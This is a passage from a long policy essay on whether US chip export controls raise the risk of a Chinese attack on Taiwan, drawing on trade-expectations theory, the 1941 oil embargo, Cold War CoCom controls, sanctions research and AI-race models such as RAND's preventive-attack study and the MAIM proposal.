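|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| D | No | No | Yes | No |

Neither of the crises with a complex value chain escalated, so in these data such a chain is sufficient for avoiding escalation. It isn't necessary, because crisis D didn't escalate even without one. Heavy trade alone isn't sufficient, since crisis A escalated despite it. *Bringing Research Closer to Reality* explains that QCA results can also depend on assumptions about combinations of conditions that are logically possible but never occur in the data.

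Pham and Scholten conclude that complex value chains are "on the whole" pacifying and that reshoring, or bringing production home, can unintentionally make peace less secure. They use the chip industry as a case study to show how this might work between Taipei, Beijing and Washington.

This supports the idea that the type of trade matters, but it can't show how much the export controls change the risk of war. QCA identifies patterns and doesn't measure the size of an effect. A study of crises also can't show whether value chains prevent crises, because it only includes cases where one occurred. Countries that make complicated products together also tend to be rich and on good terms, which might explain why their disputes stay peaceful. And no past crisis between two great powers involved a chokepoint as narrow as extreme ultraviolet lithography, let alone a dispute over territory that one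 of them regards as its own as well.

### Chips against reunification

The most common objection to the silicon shield argument is that Beijing wants Taiwan for political reasons that chips hardly affect. China claimed Taiwan long before the island had a chip industry. CFR accepts that chips raise the cost of a war but argues that China's interest in eventual unification outweighs economic concerns. It expects that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, regardless of the economic fallout.

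McCallion puts the objection as a dilemma. If economic losses can deter China, it will wait until it can make its own chips and then consider an attack. If it is willing to risk a war with the United States, which would do China far more damage, a chip shortage won't stop it.

The costs he cites differ greatly in size. A study by RAND, an American research organization, estimated that a year of severe war with the United States would shrink China's economy by 25 to 35 percent. A Chinese report estimated that sanctions like those on Russia could cost the world economy more than $2.6 trillion, even without American military intervention. By comparison, an industry study found that a year without Taiwan's contract chipmakers would cost electronic device makers worldwide $490 billion in revenue, and only part of that loss would fall on China. These figures measure different things, but they suggest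 that chips would account for a modest share of China's losses.

Even a modest loss can help deter an invasion, however. McKinney argues that China has wanted Taiwan for 75 years but has not invaded because the expected losses have outweighed the expected gains. Losing access to Taiwan's chips is now one of those losses, so McKinney thinks critics misunderstand deterrence when they object that China wanted Taiwan before chips existed. China might also consider the loss of chips more certain than American intervention, and so give it more weight than its size alone would suggest.

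In the earlier bargaining example, war would cost China 30, and it would accept any peaceful share above 20. Suppose lost chips account for 3 of those 30 points and the controls remove this cost entirely. War would then cost China 27, and it would accept only a peaceful share above 23. China would still prefer the status quo, which gives it 30. Removing the cost would lead to war only if China were already close to attacking, with a peaceful share between 20 and 23.

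The first half of McCallion's dilemma supports the critics of the controls. If China is waiting for self-sufficiency before it attacks, any policy that brings self-sufficiency forward also shortens the wait. McCallion instead concludes that Washington should ease tensions with Beijing and use the time to diversify its own supply.

McCallion thinks faith in the silicon shield probably also contributed to Taiwan's low defense spending. Feith said in Taipei that it would be concerning if Taiwan underinvested in asymmetric defense, meaning relatively cheap weapons that a small force can use against a large one. *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) describes Taiwan as now betting on drone swarms as well as chips to protect it. If doubts about the silicon shield led Taiwan to arm itself better, that could make up for some of the lost deterrence.

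### Whether the controls wear the shield down

ICLE says the controls could weaken deterrence immediately, because Chinese companies can't lose access to chips they are already forbidden to buy. The controls could also weaken it more slowly by encouraging China to build factories that could replace TSMC's.

Pham and Scholten worry mainly about the slower process. They accept that denying China advanced chips gains time, and that export controls, tariffs and subsidies for American factories each make strategic sense on their own. But they believe that together these policies push China to replace the foreign inputs that now restrain it. Ansari cites a mathematical model by Yoon and colleagues that points to a similar danger. In the model, very strict controls speed up a rival's innovation, while very loose ones let the rival keep getting around them.

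By Pham and Scholten's own account, however, this deterrent still works. They say it holds as long as China needs ASML's machines and American design software for its most advanced chips, and China still needs both.

Pham and Scholten also concede that their conclusion assumes the risk of war is spread fairly evenly between the near and distant future. Someone who thinks war is likely soon, and much less likely later, might reasonably prefer a technological lead now. Pham and Scholten reply that the lead is worth having only if enforcement is consistent, and Washington has repeatedly changed course. In July 2025, for example, it lifted restrictions on exports of chip design software.

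They would keep some controls but limit them to technologies with direct military uses, and attach expiry dates and clear conditions for removal so that China has less reason to assume the restrictions are permanent. They also favor "friendshoring". A TSMC factory in Arizona gives the United States a backup while leaving the wider network spread across allied countries. Trying to rebuild the whole supply chain in the United States would break up that network.

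Matthew Pottinger, who was deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, argues that tighter controls on chipmaking equipment could keep China dependent on imported chips. If China can't make enough chips, it has to keep importing them, and it would lose those imports in a war. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, a chapter of a 2023 report from the Hoover Institution and the Asia Society, Pottinger proposes restricting chipmaking machines, including some for older types of chip, and the components that Chinese companies need to build their own machines. Naura, China's largest maker of chip equipment, buys components from American, European and Japanese suppliers.

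Pottinger doubts that a silicon shield currently deters Beijing. But he thinks Xi would start a war only if he were optimistic about managing the consequences, and that continued dependence on foreign chips could erode this optimism. Pottinger mainly wants to stop China from dominating the chip market and threatening other countries' supplies, as the OPEC countries could with oil. Cutting off China's own supply is not his main aim, except for chips used in advanced military and surveillance systems.

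Pottinger acknowledges that the strategy could hurt American and allied companies and even slow progress in chip technology worldwide. It also requires Dutch and Japanese cooperation, and it could fail if withholding machines motivates Chinese engineers more than it hinders them. The evidence so far suggests it will mostly hinder them for the rest of this decade.

The two kinds of US export control therefore have opposite effects on deterrence. Equipment controls keep China dependent on imported chips, but chip controls leave it with fewer imports to lose. For AI chips, the net effect is probably to weaken deterrence, since China now receives few of them legally. For the much larger trade in other chips, equipment controls may give China more to lose, and for longer, than it would have without them.

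Another difficulty with Pottinger's approach is that a dependent country can fear being cut off as well as losing its supply in a war. According to the political scientist Dale Copeland's theory of trade expectations, dependence keeps the peace only as long as leaders expect trade to continue.

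## Whether the fear of being cut off leads states to war

Liberal theorists of international relations hold that trade keeps the peace because war would interrupt it. Realists, who see states as rivals for power with no authority above them, answer that a country dependent on foreign goods is vulnerable and may fight to secure them. Copeland (2022) responds to this old disagreement in *When Trade Leads to War*, arguing that trade can lead to either peace or war, depending on whether leaders expect it to last.

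### The logic of trade expectations

The argument runs as follows:

1. Trade gives a country cheap materials, markets and technology, and so the means to build military power.
2. The country comes to depend on that trade, so it would suffer if others cut it off.
3. As long as its leaders expect the trade to continue, they have a strong reason to avoid war.
4. If they come to expect restrictions, they foresee economic decline and then military decline.
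5. They may then build up their navy, put pressure on suppliers or, in the extreme case, seize what they need while they are still strong enough.

A state that tightens its control over its neighbors to secure its trade can put that trade at greater risk. When Japan did this in the 1930s, it gave Britain and the United States new grounds for restricting its trade.

In an invented example, steady trade is worth 10 to a country, compared with never having traded, but losing it would leave the country 20 worse off because it has built its factories around imports. If its leaders see a 90 percent chance that the trade will last, its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If they see a 50 percent chance, it is −5. If they value war at −3, they prefer peace in the first case and war in the second, even though only their expectations differ. They would switch at about 57 percent. If the country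 were twice as dependent, with 20 to gain and 40 to lose, the expected values would be 14 and −10. Greater dependence therefore strengthens the preference for peace when leaders are confident that trade will last, but strengthens the preference for war when they are sufficiently doubtful.

This is a form of preventive war, but here the expected decline comes from other countries' trade policies, which those countries can change. Copeland therefore puts much more faith in diplomacy than many realists do.

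In a podcast interview, Bloomberg's *How a Trade War With China Could Become a Hot War* (2025), Copeland said that at least 75 percent of the big conflicts between great powers over the past 250 years were directly related to trade. That figure rests on his own reading of the cases, and a war can be related to trade without being caused by a fear of losing it. For example, he thinks Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 partly because Ukraine might have developed its own gas fields and competed for European customers. In this account, Russia feared losing its leverage over others, which is different from fearing the loss of vital supplies.

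### Copeland's view of China

In August 2022, about six weeks before the first chip rules, Copeland compared China's need for Taiwanese chips to Japan's need for oil. If Chinese officials suspected that Washington might cut off those chips, he wrote, they might take Taiwan immediately to avoid long-term decline. He advised the Biden administration to assure Beijing that it would keep receiving chips from Taiwan, even if it could not have the Dutch machines that make them, but the October rules restricted both the chips and the machines.

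Copeland does not share the critics' conclusion, although his theory seems to support it. He told Bloomberg in July 2025 that he favored keeping the technology restrictions and thought a Chinese attack on Taiwan very unlikely. He said that China had been trying to make its own chips long before the restrictions, and that the restrictions had slowed its progress. Exports and imports together equal 38 percent of China's economic output, and Beijing does not want to endanger that trade. Copeland puts the most weight on Chinese leaders' expectation that trade as a whole will continue. President Biden had told them in 2023 that he wanted to reduce risks and was not trying to separate the two economies, and in May 2025 President Trump had backed away from his highest tariffs.

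But in the same interview Copeland said that some goods, like the gasoline in a car, matter far more than their price suggests. If Chinese leaders see AI chips this way, open trade in furniture and phones may do little to reassure them.

Copeland also expects governments to wait, diversify and hedge when American trade policy keeps changing. Washington has reversed its chip policy several times since 2022, and China has responded much as he would predict, by stockpiling and producing domestically.

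### Japan and the oil embargo

The precedent that critics of the controls cite most is the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941. Japan produced almost no oil. By the usual estimates, it bought about four-fifths of its supply from the United States and had stocks for about two years, or less in a major war. The historian Nicholas Mulder, in an interview published as ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, describes how American pressure grew over several years. The main events were these:

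- July 1937: Fighting near Beijing grew into a full-scale war between Japan and China.
- Summer 1938: President Roosevelt asked American companies to restrict some sales to Japan voluntarily. If he had formally recognized a war, the Neutrality Acts would have forced him to stop arms sales to China too.
- January 1940: The United States let its commercial treaty with Japan expire.
- Summer and fall 1940: Germany defeated France, and Japan moved into the north of French Indochina. Washington restricted exports of scrap metal and aviation fuel.
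- July 1941: Japan occupied the south of Indochina, and Roosevelt froze Japanese assets.
- August 1941: While Roosevelt was away meeting Winston Churchill, Dean Acheson at the State Department and Henry Morgenthau at the Treasury tightened the sanctions, and oil sales stopped. Britain and the Dutch government in exile also cut off supplies.
- December 7, 1941: Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

Japan's main objective was the oil of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. American bases in the Philippines stood in the way, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the US fleet from interfering.

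Mulder explains Japan's decision with "temporal claustrophobia", the historian Christopher Clark's phrase for the feeling that time is running out. Japan's leaders knew they would almost certainly lose a long war, but they expected their chances to get worse if they waited. Mulder sees the same feeling among Chinese Nationalists in 1937, some of whom wanted to fight before Japan grew stronger.

Sanctions can also alarm countries that are not their target. When the League of Nations imposed sanctions on Italy in November 1935 for invading Ethiopia, German planners met within weeks to discuss how Germany could withstand the same treatment. They wanted "raw materials freedom", and a plan launched in 1936 called for fuel independence within 18 months. Mulder thinks war with Nazi Germany was probably inevitable anyway. But the drive for self-sufficiency brought it closer and made it more brutal,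 because the resources Germany lacked were in other countries.

### How much the embargo explains

Copeland gives the embargo great weight. He told Bloomberg that Japan tried everything to get its oil back, including offering major concessions, and that Roosevelt came close to a deal three times but pulled out each time. Copeland thinks Roosevelt wanted Japan to turn south so that it would not attack the Soviet Union, which was already fighting Germany. If so, Roosevelt knowingly accepted a higher risk of war with Japan.

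Mulder's explanation is closer to overconfidence. He argues that an earlier success with Spain, together with racial prejudice, led American officials to expect that Japan would back down too. In the summer of 1940 the United States and Britain stopped oil shipments to Spain to keep its dictator, Francisco Franco, from joining Germany and Italy. Washington had to hold back only two tankers, and it lifted the restriction within weeks. But Spain was exhausted by civil war, and Hitler had no oil to spare for it, while Japan was much stronger and had a major oil producer within reach.

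Historians also disagree about what would have happened without the embargo. In the ChinaTalk interview, Jordan Schneider cited books by Eri Hotta and Michael Barnhart that hint that Japan might have attacked the Soviet Union instead. Mulder doubts this because Japan would still have needed oil. He adds that American rearmament would have reduced shipments to Japan anyway. Japan could have bought up to 60 percent of the Dutch East Indies' oil, enough for its basic needs, but it demanded too much and the talks failed.

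The order of events is another reason for caution. On July 2, 1941, before the asset freeze, Japan's leaders had decided to advance south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. The embargo was a response to an expansion already under way. It probably explains the timing of Japan's attack in December 1941 better than it explains why Japan and the United States were heading for war.

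### Oil in 1941 and chips today

Mulder compares the oil embargo to today's chip controls, though he said the situation was not yet the same. The United States, Britain and the Netherlands, which cut off Japan's oil, are now withholding vital technology from China, with Japan on their side.

Japan could hope to capture oil fields and use them. Advanced chips are different. Pham and Scholten argue that China would not control the foreign inputs that Taiwan's chip factories need even if it conquered the island, and Copeland accepts that an attack might destroy the factories. Chinese leaders would have to badly misjudge these obstacles to go to war for chips as Japan did for oil.

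Losing oil also does damage much faster than losing chips. Ships and aircraft burn oil, so each month of negotiation left Japan weaker, and its leaders could estimate when the fleet would have to stop. Chips last for years, so a country that can't buy new ones falls behind gradually. Copeland estimates that the oil restrictions were causing Japan to decline by about 20 percent a year. He told Bloomberg that even a full separation from the American economy might cause China to decline by 15 to 17 percent in total, and the chip controls affect only a small part of the trade between the two countries. China's leaders may fear an American lead in AI, but they don't face a date when their supply of chips will run out.

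Japan tried to make its own substitute for imported oil. The German chemical company IG Farben had developed a way to turn coal into fuel, and the Japanese army and navy built competing plants in Manchuria and Korea. The process wasted a great deal of energy and never met Japan's needs. China has done better with chips, although Huawei is still about four years behind Nvidia and short of memory chips. A partial substitute that keeps improving gives Beijing an alternative to war that Japan lacked. But as China's fear of a cutoff eases, the silicon shield also weakens, because China will have less to lose from a later war.

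The biggest difference may be that Japan had already been at war in China for four years. It needed oil to keep fighting, and the United States was paying for weapons for the Chinese. ChinaTalk quotes Mulder's summary of the Japanese view: "How is this not already a war against us, essentially?" China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. The Japanese case would be a closer guide to a general embargo on China during a blockade of Taiwan, when Chinese forces would be in action and using up fuel.

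In one respect, the present controls offer China less hope than the embargo offered Japan. Japan could at least try to bargain for its oil, although it would have had to withdraw from territory it had conquered. Washington has not said what China could do to qualify for the best AI chips.

### CoCom and the Cold War

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies withheld advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, and the two blocs never went to war with each other. The allies coordinated their controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Most NATO countries and Japan belonged to CoCom and met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of banned products, including computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machines. A related body handled exports to China. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) compares CoCom with today's controls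 on China.

CoCom shows that decades of technology denial need not end in war. It is weaker evidence that denial leaves the risk unchanged, because other things, above all nuclear weapons, kept the peace. Washington and Moscow might have avoided war in spite of the controls.

The Soviet Union also had less to fear from a cutoff than China has. It had its own oil and metals and traded little with the West. In Copeland's terms, it didn't depend much on trade or expect much from it, so new restrictions couldn't disappoint it much. China trades far more, which gives it a stronger reason for restraint while its trade seems secure and more to fear if that trade seems at risk.

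CoCom's controls also leaked, and a country that can steal or buy much of what it needs has less reason to feel trapped. In the early 1980s about a thousand agents of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, were working to steal foreign technology. According to a Pentagon estimate cited by Lind and Mastanduno, Soviet acquisitions cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers, made with machinery that a Japanese and a Norwegian company had supplied illegally. CoCom governments themselves approved thousands of exceptions a year during the thaw of the 1970s. China has similarly obtained smuggled chips and rented compute, and Washington is now trying to stop both.

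The record for China is less peaceful than the record for the Soviet Union. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953. But the strictest embargo on China came after China entered that war, so it can't have caused the war.

Lind and Mastanduno mainly study whether export controls work, and they are pessimistic. They also find that lists of banned goods tend to grow. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States pressed for wider restrictions, including on ordinary personal computers. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno of a daily struggle to keep the China controls narrow. A Chinese leader who knows this history may expect today's chip controls to spread to other goods, and in Copeland's theory that expectation can raise the risk of war even if the restrictions never come.

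### Do armed disputes follow sanctions?

Political scientists have also looked for patterns across many countries. Most of these studies deal with economic sanctions, which usually aim to change a government's behavior. The chip controls aim to withhold a capability, so the findings apply to them only loosely.

In *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict*, Lektzian and Sprecher (2007) found a statistically significant increase in the probability of military force after a sanction, though such an increase can be small. The link was especially strong for democracies. Elected leaders who impose sanctions commit themselves in public and find it hard to back down, but voters also want sanctions that cost them nothing, and such sanctions are a poor sign of resolve. Lawniczak (2023) similarly describes the danger that a target may become more aggressive if it sees sanctions as a sign of weak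 commitment. The chip controls have cost Nvidia billions of dollars in sales, so by this reasoning they should look more serious than a sanction that costs the sender nothing.

*Sanctioning Violence* (Peterson and Drury, 2011) examined militarized interstate disputes, which include threats and displays of force as well as fighting, between pairs of countries from 1914 to 2000. A country under sanctions was more likely to be the target of such a dispute, even from states that had no part in the sanctions. Peterson and Drury think sanctions make violence against a country seem more acceptable. But critics of the chip controls worry about violence by China, and China's neighbors seem unlikely to attack it because of US chip restrictions.

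All such studies have to account for governments imposing sanctions mostly on countries they already quarrel with. Drezner (1998) argues in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* that governments are more willing to use economic pressure against countries with which they expect frequent conflict.

Suppose that among 1,000 pairs of countries, 100 are hostile and have a 20 percent chance of an armed dispute, while 900 are friendly and have a 1 percent chance. Governments impose sanctions in 50 of the hostile pairs, and the sanctions have no effect. The sanctioned pairs then have a dispute rate of 20 percent, while the other 950 pairs have about 19 disputes, a rate of 2 percent. Sanctions appear to make disputes ten times as likely, but the rates differ only because all the sanctioned pairs were already hostile.

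Researchers can adjust for hostility, but they can't measure everything governments know about each other. Di Lonardo and Tyson, in *Deterrence and Preventive Sanctions*, call the selection problem "insurmountable" for studies of whether sanctions work. It is just as serious for studies of whether sanctions lead to war.

Older patterns may not hold today either. According to *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, by Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui, governments have increasingly replaced military confrontation with economic coercion over the past decade. If the chip controls partly replace more dangerous steps, comparing them with no confrontation at all exaggerates their risk.

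Some sanctions may even prevent wars. In *Sanctions and Preventive War*, McCormack and Pascoe (2017) use a model to show that sanctions can slow a shift in power that would otherwise lead to a preventive war. According to Peace Science Digest's summary, *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, moderate sanctions lower the chance of war, while weak or overly destructive ones can raise it. Slowing China's rise this way could remove an American motive for war, but not China's own fear of decline.

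### Measuring the peace dividend of trade

The best recent evidence for the critics comes from research on trade in general. In *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had to account for the fact that friendly countries trade more to begin with. They used the spread of cheaper air freight, which helped some pairs of countries much more than others for purely geographical reasons. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, which one of the researchers co-wrote, gives the example of Lithuania and Iraq, which are 14,000 kilometers apart by sea but less than 3,000 by air. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route and gained little. By comparing such pairs, the researchers estimated that doubling the trade between two countries reduces their chance of militarized conflict by about 30 percent. The opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which shortened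 flights between Europe and East Asia, gave a similar result.

This implies a small effect for a restriction on a single product. A rough extrapolation suggests that if the controls reduced US–China trade by 5 percent, the chance of conflict would rise by a little under 3 percent of its previous level, for example from 1 percent to about 1.03 percent. The estimate is an average over many goods and countries, so it could be far too low for a product as important as AI chips. CSIS considers narrow limits on trade defensible, and its warning is about broad efforts to separate economies.

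Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, reach a similar conclusion with a model of the United States and China. The two governments bargain over a dispute, and each understates how much a war would hurt it in order to get better terms. If both understate too much, the talks fail and war follows. The chance of peace is

(combined cost of war ÷ uncertainty)², up to a maximum of 1,

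where "uncertainty" measures how little the governments know about each other's costs. Less trade makes war cheaper and so more likely. Méjean said in VoxTalks' *The Safety Paradox* that a 20-point increase in US tariffs on China would raise the probability of war by 2 percent.

That result depends heavily on the starting point. Mayer and colleagues choose the level of uncertainty so that a dispute in 2018 was only just certain to end peacefully. Suppose, with numbers on roughly the model's scale, that war's combined cost and the uncertainty are both 29, so that peace is certain. If less trade lowers the cost to 28.7, the risk of war rises to 2 percent. But if the cost had started at 31, peace would still be certain after the same reduction.

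Trade is also a small part of what deters the two countries from war in the model. The cost of a war to the United States peaked in 2014 at 14.4 percent of its consumption, and trade ties accounted for about 1.3 points of that. The rest was mostly war damage. Mayer and colleagues study tariffs on all Chinese goods, so the effect of chip controls alone should be smaller, unless chips matter much more than their share of trade suggests.

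### Threatening a cutoff and imposing one

A second study, *Can sanctions deter wars?* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2026), applies the model to Russia and Ukraine. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukraine cut its imports from Russia by half. In the model, this reduced Ukraine's losses in a war by almost two percentage points of consumption but raised the chance of war by more than five points. The results also suggest that Western governments might have deterred the 2022 invasion by credibly threatening, in 2021, to respond with the sanctions in force by 2024.

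Russia could have avoided the sanctions by not invading Ukraine, just as Franco could keep his oil by staying out of the Second World War. The chip controls are already in force, so they don't give China the same reason to hold back. But the United States could still threaten to stop the rest of its trade with China, which is much larger.

But Beijing would have to believe the threat. Europe kept buying Russian gas after 2014, and Copeland thinks this helped convince Vladimir Putin that Europe would tolerate an invasion. The harsh response in 2022 may have made Western threats more credible, but breaking with China would cost the United States and its allies far more than breaking with Russia did.

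## Whether falling behind in AI gives China a reason to strike first

Copeland's theory concerns trade that a country is afraid of losing. Critics of the controls also describe a path to war that has little to do with trade, in which China attacks because it expects the United States to pull so far ahead in AI that China could never again stand up to it. In the bargaining model, a government might start such a preventive war if it expected a large and sudden loss of power. Whether China is in that position depends on what its leaders believe about AI and on what an attack could achieve.

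### The closing window

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argued in August 2025 that falling behind in AI could give China a reason to attack Taiwan. The American lead in AI depends largely on chips from Taiwan, and the export controls widen that lead. The next step might be artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. If Chinese leaders decided that the United States was close to AGI and that they could not keep up, they might try to slow the Americans down, as Washington has tried to slow China. An attack on Taiwan would cut the supply of chips to American data centers and also serve China's much older aim of unification.

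The opportunity would not last, because an attack would do less harm to American AI once the United States depended less on Taiwan's chip industry. A government that wanted to inflict this harm would therefore have a reason to act sooner. TSMC began making Nvidia's chips in Arizona in 2025, but it still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States will achieve meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. Several military and political dates fall before then. Xi has ordered the armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, which does not mean he has decided to invade. The Communist Party holds its next congress in late 2027, and both Taiwan and the United States elect presidents in 2028.

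The United States would depend on Taiwan's factories even without export controls. The controls matter because, as in the silicon shield argument, they leave China with less to lose from an attack. Suppose Taiwan makes 10 units of compute a year for American customers and, without controls, another 5 for Chinese ones, while China's own factories make 1. An attack that stopped Taiwan's production would leave the Americans with no new compute and China with 1 unit a year. China would lose five-sixths of its supply if there were no controls, but none of it if the controls were airtight.

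Powers-Riggs and Bresnick do not predict an attack. They expect politics to remain the main influence on Beijing's decisions about Taiwan and give reasons for Xi to wait, including a fragile economy and a military with little combat experience and recent corruption scandals.

### What Chinese leaders would have to believe

To attack Taiwan for the sake of AI, China's leaders would need to believe all of the following:

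1. AGI is near, and the first country to build it will gain a lasting military advantage.
2. The United States will be that country, and China cannot catch up by peaceful means.
3. Washington would use the advantage against China's vital interests, or even its survival as a state.
4. Stopping Taiwan's factories would delay the Americans long enough to matter.
5. The war would cost China less than waiting.

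Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, finds in its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but that it does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's and might never do so. The journal American Affairs also finds that high-level discussion in China differs from the American picture of a sprint to AGI. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, China concentrates on spreading cheap models that are nearly as good as the best, largely because US export controls limit its other options. If so, the controls may have steered China away from a race in which coming second looks fatal.

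These views could change. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought in 2025 that Beijing might be betting that talk of AGI was overblown. The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 have made that bet harder to justify. The controls could also help change Beijing's mind, since Washington evidently thinks the technology is extremely important if it forbids American companies such profitable sales.

Even if AGI is near, it might not give anyone a decisive military advantage. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a country destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one blow or stop every missile the rival fires back. The attacker could not test its plan in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep critical systems off computer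 networks. So even a country with much better technology could not safely invade a nuclear power such as China. In the same volume, Karl Mueller points out that the danger depends on what leaders believe. A Chinese government that wrongly feared a disarming strike might still attack to prevent one.

It is also unclear whether Chinese leaders think they are losing. Representative Michael McCaul told a congressional committee that China was three to five months behind, according to Defense One (2026). McCaul was worried by how small the gap was, but Chinese leaders should find it reassuring. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a Chinese AI conference, describes an industry that is short of compute but adapting. A gap of a few months could still grow much larger if AI starts to speed up its own development.

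Chinese views of American intentions are probably more suspicious. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. These military researchers consistently treated a private company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If that attitude is common, Beijing will give little weight to assurances from American AI companies.

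It is also doubtful that an attack would slow the Americans enough. Bombing or blockading Taiwan would stop the supply of new chips, but chips already in American data centers would keep working. Estimates from early 2026 put American compute at about 14 million H100-equivalents and Chinese compute at about 2 million. If the American total stopped growing, Huawei would need about 14 years to close the gap at its 2026 rate of production, or about four years if it doubled its output every year. China would also lose most of the compute that its companies rent abroad. An attack could therefore make the gap shrink slowly instead of widening, but it would not quickly put China ahead.

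A war with the United States would also do China enormous damage. AI would be a sufficient reason for war only if Chinese leaders held all five beliefs, and there is little sign that they do. AI seems more likely to push Beijing into a war that it was already close to choosing for political reasons.

### RAND's study of preventive attack

The most direct study of the question comes from two researchers at RAND. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, assume that rapid progress toward AGI continues and ask what this would mean for peace between states. They work out which variables create pressure for a preventive attack, then apply them to three scenarios. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four variables in his newsletter (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*). Applied to a Chinese attack on Taiwan, they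 come out roughly as follows:

| Variable | What it means for China and Taiwan |
|---|---|
| How large, fast and lasting the shift in power will be | Depends on whether Beijing believes in AGI |
| How well an attack would work | It would stop new chips but leave existing ones running |
| What an attack would cost | Probably more than any other way of slowing the Americans |
| Whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable | Unclear, and open to influence by both governments |

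The chip controls enlarge the shift in power away from China that its leaders can expect, and they may persuade some of those leaders that Washington is determined to hold the country back whatever China does. A leader who thinks war is coming anyway has less reason to delay it.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the change will be rapid and the first country to develop AGI will keep its lead. If armies and companies need years to make use of AGI, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

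RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* also finds that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. An earlier version of the paper reported the same finding. One plausible reason is that a country with AGI knows that the technology exists and what it can do, while a country trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast. The finding weakens the critics' case, because their scenario has China attacking to prevent an American monopoly. But it also raises a danger they mention less often, which is that the United States might strike first if it built AGI and China was close behind.

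### Sabotage short of war

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang make a more alarming forecast in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect great powers to sabotage any rival that comes close to dominating AI, and call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run and could go as far as physical attacks on data centers. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this threat can keep the peace, because a government that expects its bid for dominance to fail has less reason to make one.

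Patell and Guest place the forecasts of *Superintelligence Strategy* and RAND at opposite extremes. The forecasts differ partly because RAND studied preventive attacks that might lead to war, whereas much of the sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* would be deniable and fall well short of war. A Chinese government that feared an American breakthrough could try to corrupt a training run long before it considered landing troops in Taiwan. Such sabotage would not by itself count as armed conflict, but it could lead to it. Mueller notes that covert attacks are hard to deter by threatening retaliation, because the targeted government may not know who was responsible.

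*Superintelligence Strategy* also favors chip controls. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to track advanced AI chips and stop them from spreading, mainly to keep them away from terrorists and other rogue actors. This is compatible with MAIM as long as the great powers stay roughly level. Denying chips to China is harder to reconcile with MAIM, because if rivals sabotage whoever gets close to dominance, a policy that puts one of them far ahead makes sabotage more likely.

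Several RAND researchers have criticized MAIM. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assess it and the policies built on it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A later essay in a RAND newsletter, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects to having great powers enforce limits on AI by threatening to attack one another. It proposes relying instead on mutual restraint, reassurance and systems that can withstand an attack.

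MAIM also requires each side to see how close the other is, which may be difficult. Sarah Kreps, in the volume with Fearon's chapter, thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which neither side knows what the other can do. She believes a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, disagrees. He thinks speed leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety, and that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes its nuclear deterrent is about to fail.

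### Models and games of the AI race

RAND researchers have also modeled the AI race mathematically. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes two identical countries, one of which will certainly build AGI. Each chooses between a careful approach and a faster one that gives less attention to risk, without knowing the other's choice. The country that gets AGI first benefits more than the other, but AGI built in a hurry is more dangerous.

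An invented example with the same elements shows how this works. Getting AGI first is worth 100 and getting it second is worth 20. If both countries accelerate or neither does, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, it has a 90 percent chance. If an accelerating country builds AGI, both countries lose 30 in the first version of the example and 40 in the second.

| Choices | Payoffs if hasty AGI costs 30 | Payoffs if hasty AGI costs 40 |
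|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates, the other is careful | 65 and 1 | 56 and −8 |
| Both accelerate | 30 each | 20 each |

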